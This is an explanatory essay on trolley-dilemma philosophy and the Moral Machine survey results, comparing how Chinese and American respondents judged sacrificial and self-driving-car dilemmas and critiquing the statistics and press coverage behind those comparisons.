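# Cross-cultural trolley dilemmas and the Moral Machine results for China and the United States

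## Trolley dilemmas and what a survey of them measures

A trolley dilemma is a hypothetical case in which a runaway rail vehicle will kill several people unless someone does something that kills one person instead. Philosophers invented the first of these cases in the 1960s, and psychologists later turned them into survey questions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people. American respondents were much more likely than Chinese respondents to say that the one person should die. But the order of the three standard versions of the dilemma, from the killing respondents accepted most often to the one they accepted least, was the same in all 42 countries.

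AI systems could take on some of the values of the society that builds them, so someone comparing a future where American developers lead in AI with one where Chinese developers do may want to know how much the two publics disagree about right and wrong. Trolley surveys are a place to start because people in both countries have answered the same short questions about who should live.

### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

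All three versions are sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. A respondent endorses sacrifice by answering that the one person should die to save the others.

In each of Awad and colleagues' three stories, a man in blue sees an empty boxcar rolling out of control towards five people, fast enough to kill anyone it hits. In *Switch*, he can flip a switch to divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it would hit one person. The side track never rejoins the main one. *Loop* is the same except that the side track curves back towards the five, and only the collision with the one person would keep the boxcar from coming round and killing them. In *Footbridge*, the man is on a bridge over the track, next to a large person. If he pushes that person off, the boxcar will hit the person, slow down and not reach the five. The man in blue is too light to slow the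 boxcar himself, so he can't save the five by jumping.

Every version trades one life for five, but the versions differ in how the one death comes about. In Switch, the death is a side effect, since the five would still live if the person on the side track leapt clear. In Footbridge, it is a means, since the plan depends on a body in the boxcar's path. Footbridge also involves personal force, because the man in blue has to push the person he kills, whereas in Switch he touches only a lever. In Loop, he uses no force on anyone, but the rescue still depends on the collision. Whether he therefore intends the death is less clear. Many people find that hard to decide, according to Awad and colleagues, while the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, carried by the news service idw, simply describes the death as necessary to the rescue.

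### Foot, Thomson and the doctrine of double effect

The trolley dilemma entered philosophy as a side example in an essay on abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another; five men are working on one track and one man on the other. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime, and a judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one man would die in place of five. Foot assumed that we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. She asked what could justify the difference.

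The doctrine of double effect was the standing answer. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence, and it says that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means to the same good end. One traditional version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes, has four conditions:

- the act is in itself good or at least indifferent;
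- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a reason grave enough to justify permitting the bad effect.

The tram driver seems to pass, because he still achieves his aim if the man on the other track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. The judge fails the third condition because he needs his victim to die. If the hanging goes wrong, he must arrange the death some other way.

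Supporters of the doctrine of double effect have long had difficulty separating harm intended as a means from harm that is only a side effect. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley strictly needs only his bulk, and could claim to regret that the impact also kills him. Foot thought this sort of defence ridiculous. In her example, a party of cavers say they do not want to kill the fat man blocking the exit, only to blow him into small pieces. But she admitted that supporters of the doctrine would struggle to say where the line falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution since.

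Foot had once found the doctrine convincing but had come to think that a different distinction explained why the driver's case differs from the judge's. We have negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, which is much harder to justify. To decide between the two accounts, she imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death would be purely a side effect, yet making the gas still looks wrong, which fits her account and is a problem for double effect.

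Foot's solution depends on the person choosing being the driver, who would kill the five by doing nothing. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced him with a bystander who happens to be standing at the switch after the driver has fainted. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but doesn't kill them. So if killing one is worse than letting five die, as Thomson took Foot to hold, the bystander must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it clear enough that the bystander may throw it. The Switch case in modern surveys is Thomson's version rather than Foot's, since the man in blue is also a bystander.

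Thomson considered the idea that the wrong lies in using a person, but rejected it. She proposed a test: you use the one to save the five only if your plan would fail were he to vanish just before you acted. By this test, a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients uses him, but the bystander does not use the man on the side track. She then added a loop of track, so that the bystander does need the man, and could not believe that a few extra yards of rail made a major moral difference.

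Thomson's replacement explanation has two parts. The bystander redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and his means of doing so don't themselves violate anyone's rights, since turning a trolley wrongs nobody if it happens to miss. Pushing a man off a footbridge also redirects the threat, but toppling him wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Touch matters little on this view, and Thomson held that wobbling a low handrail so that he tips over would be just as bad as a shove. Survey respondents do seem to care about touch itself, so people's judgements can depend on factors that a philosopher might not accept as reasons. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports an effect of personal force in Eastern, Southern and Western countries alike.

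By 2008, Thomson had changed her mind and was arguing that the bystander would do wrong to throw the switch, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a paper on that reversal, notes that she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution. Chinese respondents leave the switch alone more often than American ones, and those who do so have not misunderstood the puzzle, since the philosopher who made it famous came to give the same answer.

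Thomson's evidence about other people's judgements was informal. She wrote that everybody she asked said you may not push the man off the bridge, but in the later survey of 42 countries, about half of respondents on average said he should be pushed. *Cross-cultural responses to trolley problems and their implications for moral philosophy* (2023) points out that the philosophers who agreed about the early cases all came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Nobody knew whether that agreement extended further until researchers surveyed other people.

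### "Utilitarian" and "deontological" answers

Psychologists usually describe the two answers in terms borrowed from moral philosophy. Utilitarianism says, roughly, that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Deontological theories say that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more wellbeing. Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that sacrificing the one counts as characteristically utilitarian because it leaves more people alive, while refusing counts as characteristically deontological because it conforms to the norm against killing. Part of the appeal of these labels comes from an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, which the review *Moral judgment as information processing* summarises. The theory ties deontological judgements mainly to quick emotional responses, and judgements aimed at the greater good to controlled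 reasoning.

Labelling answers by moral theory has some basis. According to a post in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel found that among 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, self-described consequentialists (a group that includes utilitarians) endorsed sacrifice more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But a person's answer doesn't reliably show which theory they hold. In 1985 Thomson would have thrown the switch, which a survey would have counted as a utilitarian answer, yet she thought that rights outweigh gains in total welfare and based her solution on them. *Trolley dilemmas from the philosopher's armchair to the psychologist's lab* (2023) argues more broadly that philosophers devised the cases to study when harm is permissible, and that treating them as a contest between two moral theories can mislead psychologists.

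Gawronski and Ng identify two confounds. The first is that a respondent makes only one choice, so someone who cares more about the outcome and someone who cares less about the killing give the same answer. People who score high on psychopathy endorse sacrifice more often than others, and it seems unlikely that they do so because they care more about the five. The second is that the utilitarian answer almost always requires action and the deontological answer almost always requires none. Suppose a man is already falling off the footbridge, his body will stop the trolley, and you could catch his arm. Catching him is now the deontological choice, and letting him fall is the utilitarian one. Someone who would neither push the man nor catch him may simply prefer not to act.

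A lower rate of sacrifice in China than in the United States could therefore have at least three explanations. Chinese respondents might give less weight to the number of lives, give more weight to the rule against killing, or be more reluctant to intervene. We can't distinguish these explanations from the answers to Switch, Loop and Footbridge alone, so describing the Chinese answers as "more deontological" assumes one of them without evidence.

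### Sacrificing one person and choosing whom to spare

Some dilemmas do not require anyone to kill. In one of Foot's cases, a doctor has a single large dose of a scarce drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others each need a fifth. Foot thought it obvious that the five should have it. In a reply to Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a doctor who gave the whole dose to the one patient would wrong nobody, since none of the five could say that the drug was owed to him in particular, and it was not wasted. She accepted that larger numbers are a good reason to help one group, but denied that a doctor who ignores them acts badly.

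Thomson asked whether we may do something that harms one person to avoid harm to five. She treated this as separate from whether we ought to save five people rather than one when we cannot save them all. Respondents to classic trolley surveys judge whether sacrificing someone is acceptable. In most of the Moral Machine, the website on which Awad and colleagues gathered their trolley data, visitors instead choose whom to spare when a self-driving car is about to kill someone. For example, they may choose between the young and the old, a contrast that Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* highlighted. The trolley cases were in a separate "Classic" mode of the same site, so the two sets of data are easy to confuse.

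People can hold any combination of views on the two questions. Someone who would refuse to push a person off a bridge might still think that a car with no brakes should hit an old man rather than a child, and someone who would push might consider age irrelevant. A gap between Chinese and American respondents on sacrifice is therefore no particular reason to expect a gap on age.

Foot's tram case, though, is already close to a choice of whom to spare, because the driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. A car whose brakes have failed is more like his case than that of Thomson's bystander. Even this comparison leaves out the different duties that may be owed to the car's passengers, other drivers and people on the pavement. The bystander, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, has no special duty towards anyone on the tracks.

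### Level and ranking

Visitors to the Classic mode saw the question "What should the man in blue do?" above two pictures and chose one. Thomson distinguished people who think morality merely permits turning the trolley from people who think morality requires it. A choice between two pictures doesn't record that difference, and someone who thinks either course would be all right still has to pick. The *level* is the share of a country's respondents who endorse sacrifice in a given case. The *ranking* is the order of the three cases by that share.

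An invented example shows how far the two can separate.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Country B | 65% | 55% | 35% |

The levels in A and B differ by 20 points in every column, but the ranking is the same. Most people in A would push the large person off the bridge, while most in B would not. Two countries can therefore agree on which killing is worse even though their majorities disagree on whether to do it.

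Suppose that nobody in either country endorses sacrifice in a harder case but rejects it in an easier one. Then out of every 100 people in A, 55 endorse sacrifice in all three cases, 20 in Switch and Loop, 10 in Switch only, and 15 in none. In B the numbers are 35, 20, 10 and 35. The countries differ only in that A has 20 more people per hundred who always endorse sacrifice and 20 fewer who never do. The shared ranking comes entirely from the 30 people per hundred in each country who treat the cases differently, since the other 70 give the same answer all three times. A shared ranking can therefore be real even if it reflects the answers of a minority in both countries.

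Because the ranking held everywhere they looked, Awad and colleagues thought basic cognitive processes explained it better than cultural norms did. They looked to features of particular societies to explain the levels. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, adopt the same split between ordering and level and agree that norms lie behind the levels, but they object that Awad and colleagues gave no evidence for the cognitive explanation. The objection seems fair. Every culture prohibits some forms of homicide, and a norm that a shove is worse than a thrown switch could be as widespread as any feature of human cognition, so either explanation would predict a ranking that holds in 42 countries.

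## What the Moral Machine found in China and the United States

In the main mode of the Moral Machine, which was separate from the trolley cases, visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Chinese and American respondents both usually spared the younger group over the older and the larger group over the smaller, but Chinese respondents did so less often. The gap for age is probably between 5 and 11 percentage points.

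### How the site built its scenes

Each scene shows two pictures of the same accident, one in which the car stays on course and kills one group, and one in which it swerves and kills the other. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include children, elderly people, executives, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer and has no option to treat the two groups alike.

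A session has 13 scenes. One is completely random, and the other twelve test species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number, with two scenes for each. To build an age scene, the software draws up to five pairs of characters of the same gender but different ages, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. It then puts the younger member of every pair on one side and the older member on the other, so the sides match in size and gender and differ only in age. "Young" here means "younger", because some of these scenes compare children with ordinary adults and include no elderly people.

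In the number scenes, the software puts the same characters on both sides, then adds at least one more to one side, so the larger group includes everyone in the smaller group. A visitor who spares the smaller group can't be doing it because its members seem more valuable, unless they think the extra character makes the larger group worse. That sometimes makes sense, since the extra character may be a criminal. The extra character may also be a cat, so "sparing more" can mean sparing a man and a cat instead of a man.

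Scenes also vary in three other ways, which brings the number of attributes to nine. Either group can be in the car's current path. The choice can be between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians. There may be no crossing signal, or one that makes a group's crossing legal or illegal. These variations multiply the 1.42 million basic scenes by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, for a total of about 25.6 million.

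A dilemma might set a boy and a woman crossing on red against a man and an elderly woman crossing on green. A visitor who spares the second pair may care little about age, or may care a good deal about it but more about the traffic light, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. Over millions of answers, though, the younger side crosses on green about as often as the older side, so the effect of the light cancels out.

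The site located visitors by their internet address. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 volunteer respondents. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

### From clicks to an AMCE

The study's main statistic is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. It comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which the options on offer differ in several respects at once. For age, the AMCE is the probability that respondents spare a group when it is the younger one, minus the probability that they spare it when it is the older one, averaged over everything else in the scene:

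AMCE = Σ [P(spared | younger, r) − P(spared | older, r)] × w(r)

Here *r* is one combination of the other attributes, such as "crossing on green, in the car's path", and *w(r)* is that combination's weight in the average. An AMCE ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the attribute has no systematic effect (*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025).

Suppose that respondents spare the younger group in 745 of 1,000 age scenes. They spare the older group in the remaining 255. The AMCE is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the figure that Awad and colleagues report for the whole world. It's easy to misread this as "49% would save the young", when the actual share is nearly three quarters. To get from an AMCE to a share, add one and halve the result:

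share = (1 + AMCE) / 2

The worldwide AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, which means respondents chose to stay on course 53% of the time.

The conversion depends on how the site paired its groups. In the age scenes, a younger group always faced an older one, so sparing one meant sacrificing the other. If half the scenes had paired two groups of the same age, age could not have affected choices in those scenes, and the AMCE would have dropped by about half. The article's supplement makes this point about five of the nine attributes. A study with different pairings could therefore find a much smaller AMCE among people with the same views.

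Averaging can also hide differences between situations. If respondents spare the younger group 90% of the time when it crosses legally and 60% of the time when it crosses illegally, and the two situations count equally, the average is 75%, which matches neither situation. The site showed scenes without crossing signals more often than scenes with them, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to stop those scenes from dominating the average. They also found that the estimates stayed about the same from the first scene of a session to the thirteenth, and whichever side of the screen a group was on. The attributes had somewhat larger effects when visitors clicked a button to read a description of the scene, perhaps because some of the small icons are hard to recognise, and the researchers conclude that their published figures may be too low.

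A harder problem is that an AMCE mixes how many people hold a preference with how consistently they act on it. If 60 of 100 respondents spare the young in six scenes out of ten and the other 40 always spare the old, the young survive in only 36% of scenes and the AMCE is −0.28. A reader would take that number to mean that the population prefers to save the old, even though 60 of the 100 respondents lean towards the young.

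The AMCE is based on the share of decisions, which is the right quantity for some purposes. Someone who wants to know how often a car that always spared the younger group would go against a country's answers needs that share, however the answers are spread over individuals. The AMCE is a poor guide to how a referendum would turn out, but it does set a minimum for the proportion of people who lean towards sparing the young. People who don't lean that way spare the young at most half the time, so if everyone answers equally many scenes, the proportion who do can't be smaller than the AMCE. A worldwide figure of 0.49 would therefore require at least 49% of respondents to lean towards the young. The true proportion could be much higher, but individual answers are weak evidence for it. About 2.3 million people made the 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each, and only two or three of those would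 have been age scenes.

### China and the United States compared

The article and its supplement do not list AMCEs by country, but the authors released the underlying data. The Moral Machine team also put a results visualizer online, where anyone can compare two countries on all nine preferences. It ranks 117 countries and rescales their AMCEs from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses these scores as a benchmark for language models and reports them for three preferences.

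China scores 0.10 for sparing the young, against 0.63 for the United States. A score of 0.10 means that China is a tenth of the way from the weakest preference in the world to the strongest, so the large gap in scores does not necessarily mean a large gap in choices. If even the weakest preference is fairly strong, most Chinese choices will still favour the young.

The supplement's plots of national AMCEs give a rough idea of how strong the weakest one is. For age, the axis starts somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4 and ends somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. A country a tenth of the way up that range has an AMCE of about 0.33 to 0.44, and a country 63% of the way up has one of about 0.48 to 0.59. Doing the same for number and status, and converting to shares, gives these estimates:

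| Preference for sparing | China, score | US, score | China, estimated share of choices | US, estimated share of choices | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the younger | 0.10 | 0.63 | 66–72% | 74–80% | 5–11 points |
| the larger group | 0.21 | 0.68 | 70–73% | 76–79% | 4–7 points |
| higher status | 0.43 | 0.52 | 64–69% | 65–70% | 1–2 points |

The last three columns are approximations read off the axes, and the exact AMCEs would narrow them. But they are good enough to show the scale of the disagreement. In a typical hundred age scenes, respondents in both countries mostly chose the younger side, and the Americans did so perhaps eight times more. The gap on number is a little smaller, and the gap on status is close to nothing. ("Status" has a narrow meaning here, because the published analysis compares only executives with homeless people.)

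Ng and Kasneci state that all the ranked countries show a net preference for the many, the young and those of higher status, so none of these three preferences reverses. The supplement's plots suggest that the same holds for sparing humans over pets, people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, and the fit over the less fit, since their axes all start above zero. That makes six of the nine preferences that point the same way in China, the United States and everywhere else in the sample.

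The remaining three preferences are for women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. All three are weak in some countries, and the axes reach down to about zero. China ranked 116th of 117 on the preference for pedestrians in the figures that Quartz took from the visualizer. Its AMCE is probably close to zero, so Chinese respondents may have slightly favoured passengers, slightly favoured pedestrians, or favoured neither. The South China Morning Post headline *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* presents what may be close to an even split as a firm national preference.

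Every country in the Moral Machine ranking favours sparing the young over the old, but China, South Korea and Japan do so less than most. China ranked 115th, South Korea 110th and Japan 103rd. About two thirds or more of Chinese choices still went to the younger side, and the Moral Machine article says only that the preference is "much less pronounced" in the Eastern group. The South China Morning Post was therefore wrong to report that Chinese and Japanese people were likely to spare the old over the young, as was Quartz to write that countries in the Eastern group were more likely to prefer saving older people.

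The ranks for sparing more people follow a similar pattern, with the United States 14th, China 113th and Japan last. Even Japan, whose score is exactly 0, must have an AMCE above 0.35 on the supplement's axis, which means that more than two thirds of Japanese choices spared the larger group.

General carelessness among Chinese respondents does not explain China's low figures for sparing the young and sparing the many. Random clicking pulls every AMCE towards zero, so it would produce both low figures, but it would also have weakened the preference for sparing people who cross legally, on which China ranked 9th in the world. Being low on both is also less of a coincidence than it seems, because the two preferences have a correlation of 0.65 across countries.

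The high rank for lawfulness suggests another possible explanation. In scenes with a crossing signal, a respondent who always spared whoever crossed on green would spare the young or the larger group only when they had the green light. A strong preference on one attribute can therefore shrink the AMCEs of others, even in people who would save a child over an old man without hesitation if nothing else differed. The pattern across countries fits this only weakly, since the correlation between sparing the lawful and sparing the many is −0.24, and between sparing the lawful and sparing the young it is close to zero. This explanation probably accounts for some of the Chinese figures at most.

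### The three clusters

Much of what people repeat about "Eastern" answers comes from a cluster analysis, in which Awad and colleagues let an algorithm sort the 130 countries by their nine AMCEs. They first turned each AMCE into a z-score, by subtracting the average over all countries and dividing by the standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They then measured the Euclidean distance between each pair of countries, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to nine dimensions. The algorithm starts with each country in its own cluster and merges clusters until only one is left. At each step, it makes the merger that adds least to the variation within clusters, a rule known as Ward linkage. The result is a tree of countries with three large branches near its root.

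The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, as well as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024), which reuses the classification to compare languages, also lists China, Hong Kong and Macau as Eastern.

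To test whether the clusters reflect culture, Awad and colleagues cut the tree lower down, into nine clusters, and compared them with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. To calculate *purity*, they labeled each cluster with its most common cultural group and found the fraction of all countries that fit their label. *Maximum matching* is stricter because each cultural group can label only one cluster. Purity was 0.589 and maximum matching was 0.542. Both were far higher than in any comparison with 1,000 random groupings, so the clusters are plainly related to culture. Still, about four countries in ten were in a cluster where another cultural group was the most common.

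Those two figures are for the nine small clusters, and the evidence for the three large ones is weaker. "The Moral Machine experiment" compared three linkage rules using two standard indices of how compact and well separated the clusters are. Ward linkage scored best on one index when there were fewer than twenty clusters, but a different rule did better on the other index when there were fewer than ten. Three clusters are therefore a reasonable way to divide the world's answers, but a different rule might have grouped countries differently. The same three groups appeared, with minor changes, when the analysis included only visitors who had looked at the pictures and not read the descriptions, so differences between translations can't explain much of the pattern.

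China's small cluster includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Thailand and Cambodia and, more surprisingly, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The United States shares its small cluster with Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and South Africa, but also with Lithuania, Tunisia, Qatar and Vietnam. Moral Machine players in Vietnam answered more like Americans than like Chinese players, although Vietnam borders China and is also ruled by a communist party.

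Countries in the same small cluster can also differ sharply on a single question. Japan ranked first in the world for sparing pedestrians, while China ranked second from last. Results for the Eastern cluster are therefore only indirect evidence about China.

### Two headline findings with different evidence behind them

People often summarise the study as showing that Eastern or collectivist cultures care less about saving the young and about saving the greater number. The article gives separate evidence for each claim.

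The claim about the young comes from comparing clusters of countries. The article reports that, averaged over the countries in each cluster, the preferences for younger characters and for higher-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. It doesn't claim this about the preference for larger numbers, which it connects instead to a feature of individual countries.

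That feature is individualism, as measured by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. His score is high for countries where people are expected to look after themselves and their immediate families, and low for countries where they can count on a wider group to look after them in exchange for loyalty. Respondents in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group. The rank correlation was 0.5, where 1 means the two rankings of countries are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between individualism and a stronger preference for sparing the young was slightly weaker.

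A correlation of 0.5 across countries allows for many exceptions, since countries' ranking by individualism accounts for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in their ranking on the moral question. The individualism score is also an imperfect measure, because it is based on 30 questions answered mostly by IBM employees around the world, who may have little in common with the people who played an online game about car crashes decades later.

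In the comparison between China and the United States, China's own figures show weaker preferences for sparing the young and for sparing the larger group, so neither claim has to rest on a cluster average that includes Pakistan or on a trend line through dozens of other countries. The preference for sparing people of higher status, such as executives over homeless people, was markedly weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others. But China's own score of 0.43 is near the middle of the world range and not far below the American 0.52, a much smaller gap than the cluster average would suggest.

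The Chinese and American publics would both mostly approve of a car that spared the larger group, and they would differ over about one scene in twenty. Awad and colleagues write that the split between individualistic and collectivistic cultures "may prove an important obstacle for universal machine ethics", but it's hard to see why it should be one between these two countries.

### How far China is from the United States

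The supplement also ranks countries by how far their answers lie from the American ones. Since the distance combines all nine preferences into a single number, it is the closest thing in the study to an overall measure of disagreement:

distance = √[(z₁ − u₁)² + (z₂ − u₂)² + … + (z₉ − u₉)²]

where the *z*s are a country's nine standardised values and the *u*s are the American ones. Canada, Australia and Britain come out closest. China is near the far end, with only about a dozen countries and territories beyond it, among them Japan, Macau and Brunei. Vietnam is closer to the United States than France is.

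Brazil ranks next to China in distance from the United States, but the two countries aren't alike. They belong to different big clusters, and the algorithm put Brazil in a small group with Poland, Ukraine and Russia. Two countries can both be far from the United States without being close to each other, especially when distance is measured across nine dimensions. The distance shows how much China's combination of answers differs from the American one. It doesn't specifically measure an East–West divide, since Brazil ranks beside China.

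The distance can also make small disagreements look big, because standardising gives all nine preferences the same weight. National AMCEs for sparing humans over pets range from about 0.3 to 0.7, a difference of some 20 choices in a hundred. Those for staying on course over swerving range only from about 0 to 0.1, or 5 choices in a hundred. Being at the opposite end of either range from the United States adds about the same amount to a country's distance, although the first disagreement involves four times as many choices. China's near-zero preference for sparing pedestrians will add a lot to its distance, even though the preference is weak across the world and Awad and colleagues consider it too weak to matter much for policy.

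Some evidence suggests that the ranking reflects real cultural differences. The World Values Survey asks about things like family, religion and politics, and countries further from the United States in their answers to it also tend to be further from it in the Moral Machine (rank correlation 0.49). In a regression on 65 countries, Awad and colleagues found that this cultural distance still predicted Moral Machine distance after they allowed for geographic distance. But cultural and geographic distance together explained only about 18% of the variation. For countries with little more than a hundred respondents, some of the rest is bound to be chance.

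## Trolley surveys: one ranking of cases, different levels of acceptance

In each of the 42 countries that Awad and colleagues surveyed, more people endorsed sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge, but the level of support varied considerably between countries. In China, 58% of respondents would flip the switch and 32% would push the large person off the bridge, according to the press release on idw. The averages over all 42 countries were 81% and 51%. An older survey with random samples also found Chinese respondents less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person, so the gap between the two countries looks real. It is much less clear that the shared ranking comes from a shared way of thinking, because different moral rules would put these three cases in the same order.

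### Chinese and American answers

Awad and colleagues collected the answers between June 2017 and March 2019. Visitors saw the three cases in random order and in one of ten languages. The researchers kept only people who answered all three, from countries with at least 200 such people. The respondents were volunteers, many of them young, college-educated men. With each country weighted equally, 81% endorsed sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

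The article plots each country's percentages but doesn't print the numbers, and the press release gives them only for China, Germany and Vietnam. In Germany, 82% would flip the switch and 49% would push. According to the release, most Western countries are close to Germany on Switch, and Awad and colleagues write that the United States is among the most accepting Western countries. The American figure for Switch is therefore probably in the eighties, about 25 points above China's. The American figure for Footbridge is probably above Germany's 49%, which is at least 17 points above China's.

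In Switch, most people in both countries would let the one person die. The majorities may differ in Footbridge, where two thirds of Chinese respondents would not push the large person, while Americans were probably split about evenly or leaned towards pushing.

The Chinese figures are not simply Western figures moved down by a fixed amount. Germany is a convenient comparison because it is so close to the average. If we subtract 24 points from both German figures, Switch matches China but Footbridge comes out too low. We get closer by replacing 29 of every hundred Germans with people who never act in either case:

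| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82% | 49% |
| Germany, minus 24 points in each case | 58% | 25% |
| Germany, with 29% replaced by people who never act | 58% | 35% |
| China | 58% | 32% |

The Chinese results look much like Western results with a larger group of people who refuse every time. The percentages don't show why these people refuse, and other mixtures of respondents would also fit. Careless clicking can't be the main cause of the difference, because random clicks pull every figure towards 50%. In Germany, for example, they would still have left the Footbridge figure near 50%.

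Because the same people answered all three cases, at least 26% of Chinese respondents must have endorsed sacrifice in Switch and rejected it in Footbridge.

The levels can also change over time. Awad and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of sacrifice in cases like Footbridge rose steadily over recent decades and reached about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. A national level from 2019 describes one group of people at one time, so we shouldn't treat it as a permanent trait of the country.

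### Which gaps between cases vary across countries

Awad and colleagues used funnel plots to test whether people in different countries separate the three cases to the same degree. These plots set each country's result against its sample size. Small samples give noisy results, so their points scatter widely. As samples grow, the points converge in a funnel shape if the true value is the same everywhere, but stay spread out if countries differ.

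Suppose the true gap between Switch and Loop is 9 points in every country and one respondent in five answers the two cases differently. In samples of 200 people, chance alone would put most measured gaps between 3 and 15 points. In samples of 20,000, most would fall between 8.4 and 9.6 points.

The gap between Switch and Loop followed this pattern. It varied a lot among countries with few respondents and converged among countries with many, on an effect size that Awad and colleagues put at about 0.10. Their measure is Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

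h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The average shares of 81% and 72% actually give *h* = 0.21. Either the countries with the largest samples have an unusually small gap, or the researchers left out the factor of two in the formula for *h*. The difference hardly affects their conclusion, because psychologists usually call an *h* of 0.2 small too.

The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more among countries with more respondents than among countries with fewer. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge.

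Part of that inference is sound, since chance can't explain why large samples disagree. But the disagreement could have causes other than culture. Different kinds of people may have visited the site in different countries, and a push may sound more violent in one translation than in another. The spread also grew with sample size, which is odd. If countries differed by some typical amount, the spread would shrink towards that amount as larger samples reduced the noise. The countries with the most respondents may happen to differ from one another more than most countries do.

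### China and the United States within their regions

The chart in Awad and colleagues' article orders the countries of each continent by their average over the three cases. Among the ten Asian countries and territories, Vietnam comes first, followed by Israel, Turkey, India, Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and finally China. The United States comes first of six in the Americas, ahead of Mexico and Canada.

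A comparison of the United States with China therefore pairs one of the most accepting Western countries with the least accepting Asian one. Awad and colleagues warn that earlier surveys may have overestimated the difference between East and West because they often compared the United States with China or Japan.

Vietnam shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Among Vietnamese respondents, 66% would push the large person off the bridge, compared with 49% in Germany and 32% in China. The gap between Vietnam and China, two Asian neighbours, is twice the gap between Germany and China. Vietnamese visitors also resembled American ones in the self-driving car scenarios. Low acceptance looks more like an East Asian pattern than an Asian one, since Hong Kong, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China fill the last five places. Awad and colleagues also used this variation within Asia to look for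 causes. Their main candidate is relational mobility, the ease with which people can form new relationships and leave old ones.

Britain is also atypical of Western countries, ranking second of 24 in Europe, behind Czechia. This matters for studies such as *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014), which found that Chinese participants were less willing than British ones to sacrifice one person for five.

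None of this narrows the gap between the United States and China. Regional averages would understate that gap, so it is better to compare the two countries directly.

### Other surveys of Chinese and American respondents

Awad and colleagues relied on volunteers, so the best check on their results is a survey of randomly selected people. *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* (2012) reports one by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, who put three trolley cases to 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. Chinese respondents endorsed sacrifice less often than Americans or Russians in all three cases. In each country, respondents accepted Switch more readily than Loop, a difference that small surveys tend to miss.

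Gold and colleagues report that only 52% of their Chinese sample agreed that it was "morally permissible" to flip the switch. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so we can't say whether a majority of the population agreed. The figure is close to the 58% from the Moral Machine website, even though the surveys were done years apart, with different questions and different ways of choosing respondents. If anything, we'd expect more people to call an act permissible than to say that the man should do it. The two results are unlikely to be this close by chance, and it is hard to attribute the low Chinese level to who happened to visit one website.

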